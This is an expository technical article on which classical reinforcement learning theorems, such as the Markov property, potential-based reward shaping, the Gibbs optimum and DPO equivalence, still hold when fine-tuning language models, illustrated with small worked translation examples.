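# Which formal guarantees survive the move from tabular reinforcement learning to language model fine-tuning

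## What do the classical theorems assume, and what changes when the policy is a language model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Much of its theory concerns small problems whose possible situations could all be listed. Developers later used its methods to train language models, which continue text, to follow instructions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of this approach to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Papers on fine-tuning still cite the classical theorems to justify an objective or an update rule, but many of the proofs rest on conditions that no language model meets.

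### A decision process two tokens long

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, a reward for each step and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A state that contains the whole preceding text meets this condition almost by construction. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

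Suppose a user asks a model to translate the French word "merci". The model writes two tokens (words or word fragments) and stops. The first token is "thank" or "many", and the second is "you" or "thanks". The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token appended. All reward comes after the second token: 1 for "thank you", 0.5 for "many thanks", and 0 for the other two answers. The policy starts with "thank" with probability 0.6. After "thank" it writes "you" with probability 0.9, and after "many" it writes "thanks" with probability 0.5.

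The return is the sum of rewards from some step onward, each multiplied by γ for every step of delay. At the prompt, "thank you" has a return of 1 if γ = 1 and 0.9 if γ = 0.9. Language model training commonly sets γ to 1, since responses have finite length. The value V(s) is the average return from state s under the policy. With γ = 1, the value is 0.9 after "thank", 0.25 after "many", and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.64 at the prompt. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return after action a in state s, and the advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). At the prompt, "thank" has an advantage of +0.26 and "many" has one of −0.39.

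Policy gradient methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. They move the policy's parameters θ along the gradient of the expected return J:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives such formulas by differentiating the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions. The terms for the environment drop out because they do not depend on θ. Subtracting the value of the state changes the variance of the estimate but not its mean.

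*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) defines a tabular policy as one with a separate parameter for every pair of state and action. The translation example has three states with a choice to make and two actions in each, so its table has six entries, and training can change the entry for "you" after "thank" without changing the rest. A real model's table would be too large to store, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 500 tokens, a single prompt has more than 10^2,349 possible responses. Instead, one network computes all the probabilities from shared parameters, so changing one probability changes others. This is called function approximation, a term that also covers using a network to compute values and rewards.

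The example can also be described more coarsely, with one state (the prompt) and four actions (the complete answers). This is the response-level bandit, whereas the description used so far is the token-level MDP. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that standard practice mixes the two, because the reward scores a whole response while the optimiser works token by token. A theorem proved for one description may need a new proof for the other.

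### The fine-tuning pipeline

Classical reinforcement learning usually starts from a random policy, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that already writes fluent text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, set the pattern by first training the model to imitate human demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

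Next came preference data. For each prompt in a set of 33,000, labellers ranked between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link from pairs to rewards. It assumes that for a prompt x, response y₁ beats response y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The developer fits a reward model r_φ, usually a language model with a single number as its output, by minimising

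L(φ) = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ],

where y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the one that lost.

The policy then trains against this reward model. Its target is the KL-regularised objective:

maximise over π: E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. In the translation example, let the original policy be the reference, and suppose the trained model always writes "thank you". The reference gave that answer a probability of 0.54, so the divergence is log(1/0.54), about 0.62. At β = 0.1 the penalty, β times the divergence, is 0.06, while the gain in reward is 0.36. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty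 keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety. Among all possible distributions, the one that maximizes expected reward minus the penalty is the Gibbs policy, proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Two algorithms dominate the search for a good policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It maximises

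E[ min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ], where ρₜ = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

and π_old is the policy that wrote the current batch of responses. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. On seven robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. PPO also needs a second network, the critic, to estimate the values behind each advantage.

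Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. The algorithm samples G responses to the same prompt, scores them r₁ to r_G, and sets

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

for every token of response i. It keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. If two responses out of eight are right and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the right ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the prompt teaches the model nothing.

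Rewards of 0 and 1 are typical of mathematics and programming, where no reward model is needed because an automatic checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many developers switched off the KL penalty entirely when they moved to such rewards. Practice in 2026 is mixed. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses the standard deviation and a penalty of β = 0.04, the value in the original GRPO work. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses neither and has no reference model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) also drops both, and it drops the penalty because two copies of the model did not fit into the memory of the two processors used. "GRPO" therefore refers to a family of objectives, and a theorem about the KL-regularised objective applies only to the members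 that keep the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut through the pipeline. In the 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues solved the Gibbs formula for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model. That gives a loss on the policy itself, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

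Current recipes run several such stages in sequence, and any one theorem covers at most one of them. Lambert, for example, describes models from 2026 whose developers train specialists by reinforcement learning and then merge them by distillation, in which one student model learns from several teachers.

### Where the proofs can break

Three gaps separate this pipeline from the setting of the classical proofs.

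The most obvious change is function approximation. Some proofs rely on improving the policy in one state while holding it fixed everywhere else, and that step fails when all states share parameters. A network of fixed size may also be unable to represent the best policy, which a table always can. Many theorems assume realisability, meaning that the function in question lies in the class that training searches.

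Proofs that use exact gradients or exact preference probabilities describe averages, but a training run sees only a finite sample. Data was limited even at the scale of InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model overfit after a single pass over the comparisons when they were all shuffled into one dataset, and that labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues separate this sampling error from the error caused by the limits of the network. In their analysis of policies built on linear features, the statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of samples N grows, while the approximation error remains however much data is collected.

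The last difference is that states are long strings of tokens. Training visits only a tiny fraction of them and rarely visits a long one twice. A proof that requires visits to every state therefore no longer applies, and a bound that grows with the number of states becomes vacuous, meaning it is true but rules out no possible outcome.

### Objective, optimum and path

How much a gap between a theorem's assumptions and practice matters depends on what kind of statement the theorem makes. Some theorems describe an objective and hold for every policy. The policy gradient formula is one of these. Its derivation requires probabilities that are differentiable in θ, whether they come from a table or a network. Other theorems, such as the Gibbs formula, describe the optimum of an objective but don't establish that any procedure finds it. The strongest guarantees are about the path of an algorithm,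 for instance that repeated updates converge or that no update makes the policy worse.

The translation example shows how far these can come apart. Take a crude policy that ignores its first token when it picks the second. It has two adjustable quantities: the probability p of "thank" and the probability q of "you". Its expected reward is

J = pq + 0.5(1 − p)(1 − q).

The best choice is p = q = 1, which always produces "thank you", and the crude policy can represent it. But if training starts at p = q = 0.2, the slope of J with respect to p is 1.5q − 0.5 = −0.2, and by symmetry the slope with respect to q is the same. Both probabilities fall, the slopes stay negative, and training settles on "many thanks", with a reward of 0.5. A softmax table, which has a separate entry for the second token after each first token, reaches "thank you" from the same starting probabilities when its scores are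 trained by the same exact gradient ascent in small steps. The rewards, the best policy and the gradient formula are identical in the two cases, so the different outcome comes from sharing one parameter.

Published theorems about paths can also guarantee less than their wording suggests. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policies its algorithm generates converge. The proof treats the whole response as one action and uses exact averages, while the loss used in training is computed per token and averaged over sampled responses. The theorem also doesn't identify the policy that the sequence converges to. This matters because, in the paper's experiments on a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, two simpler variants without clipping trained stably but still degenerated into trivial outputs that earned the reward for correct formatting.

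So each theorem needs to be checked in three ways, and it can pass the first test but fail the other two. The first is whether the theorem holds for the language model problem, where parameters are shared and states are strings. The second is whether its guarantee carries over to the training algorithm, which has finite data and may stop far from the optimum. The third is whether it gives a usable number or rule, such as a value for β, a step size or an amount of data.

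Six results could carry over to language model fine-tuning. Reward shaping invariance holds that adding a certain kind of bonus, built from a function of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. Bradley-Terry identifiability concerns how much of the reward we could recover from unlimited comparisons. The closed-form optimum is the Gibbs policy. The DPO equivalence relies on that form and holds that fitting the policy directly to preferences should give the same result as learning a reward and then optimising it. The last two results concern the course of training. One is that policy gradient methods converge to the best policy, and the other is that each update improves on the previous one.

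## Is a string of tokens a Markov state?

Most proofs of these results start from a Markov decision process. The next word in a text depends on more than the last one, but this common objection to carrying the proofs over does not apply, because fine-tuning does not use the last token as its state.

In symbols, the Markov property is

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ)

The reward must also depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the state is only the last token, and a model completes both "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Peru is" with "Paris". The state ("is") and the action ("Paris") are the same in both cases, but only the first answer deserves a reward. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) rejects the last token as a state for this reason and uses the whole context window.

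The full prefix (the prompt plus all tokens so far) is trivially a Markov state because it contains every earlier state and action. Any process becomes Markov if its state includes the full history. In other settings, the Markov property is useful because many histories can share one state, but each prefix corresponds to only one history. In chess, for example, many different games lead to the same position, and a lesson about that position applies to all of them.

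### A tree of prefixes

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) models the transitions as deterministic, since a prefix and a chosen token determine the next state. Every action makes the text longer, so no state recurs within a response, and exactly one path leads to each state. The states form a tree with the prompt at the root and the finished responses at the leaves.

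Because each state is the full token history, the states form a tree, which makes some of the theory easier. Returns stay finite with γ = 1, and a single sweep from the leaves back to the root would compute every value exactly. A potential for reward shaping can also depend on the whole history. However, classical proofs often need γ < 1, and their error bounds contain the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is infinite at γ = 1. Versions of these proofs for finite responses have bounds that grow with response length.

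Treating the whole string as the state makes the number of states enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens. Most of them are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that the number of plausible strings of K tokens is proportional to T × b^(K−1), where T is the vocabulary size and b is the number of sensible continuations at each point. Even with b = 2, that gives about 3 × 10^34 plausible strings of 100 tokens. A tabular method improves the entry for a state by averaging over repeated visits, but almost no long prefix is visited repeatedly. The model's output for a new prefix therefore depends on parameters shared with other prefixes.

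Prefixes near the root are an exception. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, sampling six responses per prompt. At least two responses shared a prefix in all but 12 of the 6,700 groups. One common opening token counts as sharing, so this figure alone is weak evidence about states deep in the tree. But they also found that the shared portion of the responses grew sharply as training converged.

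### Does the tree collapse into a single choice?

If the state only records past actions, we might doubt that there is any sequential decision to make. According to a sceptical argument from 2025, two structural assumptions common in practice reduce the token-level MDP to a response-level bandit and GRPO to filtered supervised fine-tuning. The first is that the state is the prefix. The second is that the reward arrives at the end and is credited equally to every token.

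The second step is easy to see when rewards are 0 or 1. If a fraction p of a group is right, GRPO gives each right response an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). The update makes right responses more likely and wrong ones less likely, and ignores groups in which all responses score the same. The filtered alternative does the same with equal weights. In its proponents' experiments on school mathematics problems, it scored 91.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, against 92.1% for GRPO. The gap was wider on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, where it scored 65.9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, against 71.4% for GRPO.

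For the objective, generating a response token by token is equivalent to a bandit problem in which the whole response is one action. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the response, and any distribution over responses factors back into token probabilities. Both descriptions therefore assign the same expected reward to every policy and have the same optimum. Theorems about objectives and optima apply to both, as long as the model generates the whole response itself. *SPPO* (2026) deliberately uses the bandit description, with a value function that depends only on the prompt and estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem.

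But the two descriptions differ in what an algorithm can learn from a sample. Suppose the translation model from the previous section writes "thank thanks", which earns a reward of 0. The value at the prompt was 0.64, so response-level credit gives both tokens −0.64. With values for the intermediate prefixes, "thank" gets 0.9 − 0.64 = +0.26 and "thanks", the actual mistake, gets 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Averaged over many samples, response-level credit for "thank" also comes to 0.9 × 0.36 − 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.26, so the expected gradient is the same. But response-level credit is noisier, and the noise grows with the length of the response. Equal credit is therefore a design choice in GRPO and similar algorithms, not a requirement of the token-level MDP.

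Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, derives the collapse from deterministic transitions alone, but mistakenly drops the sum over the states that follow the first token, as if the prompt determined the path. The next state is certain only once the model has chosen a token. If training raises the probability of "thank" from 60% to 90%, the share of responses that pass through the state after "thank" rises with it. The mistake matters in practice because Cai uses the result to argue for optimising without a penalty on the distance from the old policy.

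The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every policy gradient method reinforces actions that turned out well, including methods that train robots. Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, these methods train on data that the current policy produces, and they penalize failures. Nie (2026) argues in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that the source of the prefixes matters as much as the form of the loss. In one experiment, a teacher damaged by aggressive fine-tuning scored 42.0% on school mathematics. A student trained on this teacher's continuations of the student's own prefixes scored 46.6%, slightly above the original model's 44.8%. The main results include no student trained on the teacher's prefixes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the prefixes' source.

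Even GRPO credits a shared prefix according to the average outcome of the responses that begin with it. Suppose a group consists of "thank you" twice, "thank thanks" once and "many thanks" once, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0.5. The group mean is 0.625. The three responses that begin with "thank" average 0.667, and their advantages (before division by the standard deviation) add up to 3 × (0.667 − 0.625) = 0.125. The 0.667 is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of the prefix "thank". Sullivan and Koller prove that, with a token-averaged loss and one update per batch, GRPO is always equivalent to crediting prefixes this way. The equivalence only regroups the terms of the same update, so it adds no information. Where no responses share a prefix, each token still gets the credit of its whole response.

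Other methods estimate prefix values directly. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes VinePPO, which restarts generation from intermediate prefixes and averages the rewards of the continuations. VinePPO outperformed PPO in its own paper's mathematics tests but needed many extra samples. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) trains a value function that takes other responses and their outcomes as input during training. PPO then computes each token's advantage from the change in value between one prefix and the next, which only works if the values are accurate. This method outperformed strong baselines. A few months earlier, Yang and colleagues had described it as an open question whether methods that rely more on such estimates could beat whole-response returns.

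Changing the second assumption can also help. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) extract a reward for each token from a model trained with DPO, then run PPO with those rewards. They matched ordinary PPO with an eighth of the data. Their method relies on the token-level reading of DPO, which, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, treats β log(π_θ/π_ref) at each token as that token's reward. These token scores always exist because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, but that doesn't guarantee their quality.

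### When the text is not the whole state

The tokens so far form a Markov state only if they contain everything that affects what happens next. This condition holds when a model writes one response to one prompt and a fixed function scores the text. It often fails for agents, which call tools, browse websites and talk to users over many turns. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore models agents as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which a hidden state produces the observations the agent receives.

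Two identical transcripts can have different continuations. For example, a web page may show an item as in stock when another customer has just bought the last one. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) conditions the policy on the full history of observations and actions. This restores the Markov property, because each possible observation has a definite probability given the history and the next action. The policy gradient formula and the guarantee that a best policy exists still hold, but results that need deterministic transitions do not. Suppose a tool flips a fair coin and the reward is 1 for heads. With β = 1, the Gibbs formula applied to whole transcripts would make heads come up 73% of the time, which no policy can achieve. A valid version must reweight only the model's own actions, using the value of each action in place of the final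 reward.

Hidden state also makes it harder to measure how much an action contributed to the reward. Restarting from a prefix restores the text but not hidden state such as a website's database. Zhang proves that text, actions and rewards may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. In the proof, the action always matches a hidden variable and every observed reward is 1, so the data are compatible with either answer. This is a serious problem when learning from logs of people or agents who saw more than the transcript records. It does not arise in the same way when the model samples its own actions from the recorded text, because those actions cannot depend on anything else.

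Long tasks cause another failure because the history no longer fits into the context. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that a model with a finite context window is a Markov chain whose states are windows of text. Text generation is therefore still Markov after truncation, but the reward may depend on text that was cut. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) examines software that hides old observations from an agent or replaces them with a summary.

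Suppose an agent has two steps and earns a reward of 1 only if it runs a database update exactly once. Its context has lost the record of the first step, so both steps look the same, and the agent runs the update with probability p each time. The expected reward is 2p(1 − p). Always running the update and never running it both earn 0, while the best policy, p = 0.5, earns 0.5. With the full record, the agent could earn 1. The theorem that some deterministic policy is optimal therefore fails for this shortened context. Greedy improvement fails too. At p = 0.4, running the update has the higher average value at both steps (0.6 against 0.4), yet switching to always running it cuts the expected reward from 0.48 to 0. Results that rely on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of its successors, no longer hold when the context is truncated in this way. The policy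 gradient formula remains valid if the advantages are computed from actual returns, because its derivation doesn't require the model's input to be a Markov state.

Summaries have the same weakness unless they keep everything relevant. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent writes a summary when its context runs low, then continues from the summary and the most recent turns. *MaxIM* (2026) treats such a summary as a textual belief state. In POMDP theory, a belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the history. That belief state is always Markov, but a summary with a limited number of tokens may not be.

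Writing a summary is one more action, and *RECAP* (2026) derives a valid policy gradient for it on that basis. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) argues that summaries make policy gradients biased, because the policy then influences its own observations. But a policy influences which states it visits in any decision process, including the translation example. The problem *FoldAct* describes does arise when an algorithm reuses responses from an older policy, as PPO does with or without summaries. *FoldAct*'s remedy penalises differences between the model's behaviour with the summary and with the full history. It raised one question-answering score from 34.9 to 38.5 and lowered another from 33.3 to 32.9.

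Some systems delete a model's private reasoning between turns. If a model picks a number for a guessing game in its private reasoning and the system then deletes that reasoning, the visible conversation no longer determines which answers are consistent with the number. Different histories then lead to the same context, so the states no longer form a tree, and arguments that rely on a single path to each state no longer apply. The Bellman equation also fails if the reward depends on the deleted text, but it still holds if the reward depends only on the visible conversation.

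Users also have hidden state. *MaxIM* gives a user's persona, intent and mood as examples, and these can change during a conversation. Two people may type the same request and want different things. There is still a best policy given the full conversation, but it is best on average over the users who might have written that text, and it is not guaranteed to give the optimal answer for the particular user.

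Rewards can also depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a forecast came true or which version of a software library the tests used. If these facts follow a fixed distribution, we can replace the reward with its average given the text, and theorems about expected reward still apply. If the distribution changes during training, the same response can earn a different average reward at different times. Convergence theorems that assume a fixed reward function no longer apply, even when the prefix records every token.

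## Does reward shaping still leave the best policy unchanged?

A model that writes 500 tokens and then receives a single score learns little about which tokens helped. Developers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. A poorly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the classical theorem, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres because it could collect the bonus again on every lap.

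Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa. If γ = 1, every episode must also end eventually, and the potential must be zero once it has ended. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, a step towards the goal raises the potential by 3 and a step back lowers it by 3, so a full lap earns no bonus.

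### Adding up the bonuses

The proof that Klassen presents works through the Bellman equation. It subtracts Φ(s) from the optimal action values and shows that the result solves the shaped problem. That argument compares the best actions state by state, which doesn't help with a network that cannot adjust each state separately. But for text a simple sum is enough. Let s₀ be the prompt, s_T the finished response, and γ = 1. Then the bonuses add up to

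Σₜ [ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If Φ(s_T) = 0, every response to the same prompt loses exactly Φ(s₀), whatever tokens it contains. Averaging over prompts and responses gives

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(prompt)].

The model does not choose its prompts, so the last term is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies and the differences in expected return between them. The best policy among those a particular network can represent, or within any other restricted class, also stays the best, even if the class does not contain the best policy overall.

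The argument also covers several complications from the previous section. It holds when a tool returns random output, because the terms cancel along every possible path. It also holds when an agent's context has lost part of the history, provided that the potential added on arriving at a step equals the potential subtracted on leaving it. For the same reason, developers can retrain the potential between batches without changing the best policy, as long as each response uses one version throughout. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the established guarantee covers fixed potentials. The online chapter *Reward Shaping* credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending it in 2012 to potentials that vary over time.

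A constant shift also leaves the exact gradient unchanged, so the crude translation policy from the first section would still settle on "many thanks" with any valid potential. Sampled updates, however, can depend on Φ. For learners that store action values, Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values.

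An example with four-token answers shows the cancellation. The prompt asks for a translation of "merci beaucoup", and the model can answer "thank you very much", with a reward of 1, or "many thanks to you", with a reward of 0.5. The potential is 0.3 at the prompt. After each successive token, it is 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0 for the first answer, and 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for the second.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
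|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thank you very much", original reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Shaped reward | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| "many thanks to you", original reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bonus | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Shaped reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The individual tokens now have quite different rewards, but each answer's total falls by 0.3, so the gap between them is still 0.5. A policy that writes the first answer 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.8 before shaping and 0.5 after it.

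### The same result with a KL penalty

The KL penalty depends only on the trained policy and the reference policy, so shaping the reward does not change it. The shaped objective is again the original one minus E[Φ(prompt)], so the ranking of all policies stays the same here too.

We can also follow the optimum token by token. With a KL penalty, the value of a state is a "soft" average over the next tokens:

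V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

and the best policy is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β ).

At the last token, V(s′) and Φ(s′) are both zero, so shaping subtracts Φ(s) from Q(s, a) for every token a. This constant comes out of the logarithm in V(s), so V(s) also falls by Φ(s). One token earlier, the bonus adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the next value has fallen by Φ(s′), so Q(s, a) again changes by −Φ(s). The same steps apply at every earlier token, so Q − V and the policy stay the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding shift for an entropy bonus with γ < 1. For finished responses, working back from the last token replaces the paper's fixed-point argument.

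In the example, suppose the reference policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and β = 0.25. The rewards differ by 0.5, so the Gibbs formula makes the better answer exp(0.5/0.25) ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other, giving it a probability of 88%. The shaped totals of 0.7 and 0.2 also differ by 0.5, so the probability is still 88%.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged when there is no penalty. With a penalty, doubling the reward changes the best policy just as halving the penalty's weight β does, and raises the better answer's probability to 98%.

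### Where generation stops

The condition at the end of the text is easy to break by accident. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the general sum leaves a term γ^N Φ(s_N), where s_N is the final state. This term depends on earlier actions, so it can change the best policy. In the paper's example, one final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. A learner with γ above 10/99 then prefers the state with no reward. Grześ also points out that a state counts as final even if the episode stops there only because it reached a step limit.

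Language model training sets such a limit on response length. Suppose the limit in the translation example is six tokens and the model writes "thank you very very very very". The unfinished text gets a reward of 0. But if the potential comes from a network that estimates how promising a prefix is, it may still be 0.9 when generation stops. The shaped return is then 0 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is higher than the 0.2 for "many thanks to you". The complete answer "thank you very much" still has the highest return, 0.7, so the optimum without a KL penalty happens to stay the same here, but the ranking changes. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy changes too, because the leftover 0.9 multiplies the probability of the repetitive text, relative to any finished answer, by exp(0.9/0.25), about 37.

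Setting the potential to zero wherever generation stops fixes this, whether the model ended the response or reached the length limit. The last token's bonus then subtracts the potential of the state before it. Grześ had earlier suggested giving the last step no bonus, but that leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum. A mismatch between the discount in the bonus and the discount in the returns also leaves a remainder. If the code computes the bonus with γ = 0.99 while returns are undiscounted, every intermediate state contributes −0.01Φ(s). For a 500-token response with potentials around 0.8, this adds up to about −4, a heavy length penalty when the task reward is at most 1.

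Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode gives every attempt that misses the goal the same return, as Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. A mathematical solution with nine correct steps and a wrong answer earns the same total reward as gibberish, even if its individual steps earned large bonuses. To keep shaping drawing the learner towards the goal, they left the final potential in place and trained two learners on the same experience. One chooses the actions and learns from the shaped reward, while the other learns from the original reward and supplies the final policy. This restores the guarantee only for methods that can learn from actions another policy chose.

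The requirement that Φ be zero at the end of a response matters even more for text than for most problems. Exactly one path leads to each prefix, so for any token-level bonus we can define Φ(s) as the sum of the bonuses collected on the way to s. The bonus at each token is then a difference of two potentials. Since every bonus for text can be written this way, the theorem's guarantee depends entirely on Φ being zero at the end. In practice, we can add up the bonuses over a finished response. If the total depends only on the prompt, the bonuses don't change the ranking of policies.

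### Which other changes are safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, showing that any bonus that isn't potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies unless we know more about the decision process. We do know more about text generation, where the states form a tree, so the converse doesn't settle which reward changes are safe there. Skalse and colleagues give exact conditions for safe changes when the process is known, assuming finitely many states and γ < 1.

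A new reward R₂ has exactly the same optimal policies as the old reward R₁ if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality precisely when a is an optimal action under R₁. Here Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward. The condition allows far more than potential-based shaping does, because a developer can lower the reward for a suboptimal action as far as they like.

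That freedom is of little use for a language model. If the reward of "many thanks to you" falls from 0.5 to 0, "thank you very much" is still the best answer, but under the KL penalty its probability rises from 88% to 98%. A restricted network may also be unable to reach the best policy, and then the order of the remaining policies matters. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole order may be prudent when the learning algorithm might miss the global optimum. For a single prompt, their results on preferences between distributions of outcomes imply that only potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant preserve that order.

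Even fewer changes to the reward preserve the soft-optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only ones that do are potential-based shaping, moving reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the average the same, and combinations of the two. In text, each token leads to a single next state, so only shaping remains. Multiplying the reward by a constant can change the soft-optimal policy when β is fixed.

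The proof for text with γ = 1 takes two lines. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

If two rewards r₁ and r₂ have the same best policy, the left side is the same for both, so r₂ − r₁ = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ = V₁ − V₂. Both values are zero at the end of the text, so Φ is zero there too. The argument assumes that the reference policy gives every token a positive probability, as a softmax does, and that the two best policies agree after every prefix. Because of the second assumption, it can't be used to recover a reward from a sample of responses.

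### DPO's log-ratios as shaped rewards

*From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) uses the same identity to derive DPO for the token-level MDP. The identity equates the per-token log-ratio, which DPO treats as a reward, with the true reward plus a potential-based bonus whose potential is the optimal soft value V. The two rewards therefore have the same best policy. They also imply the same Bradley-Terry probabilities for two responses to the same prompt, because the bonus shifts both responses' total rewards by V(prompt). The paper uses this to prove that a log-ratio can represent every token-level reward up to shaping, so the form of DPO's reward does not restrict which preferences it can fit.

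Klassen notes that using the optimal value as the potential makes the shaped optimal value zero everywhere, which should make learning easy. A learner can then pick the next token by its immediate shaped reward, without looking ahead. Adding the same constant to every token's score in a state leaves a language model's softmax probabilities unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues identify this constant with the free choice of potential.

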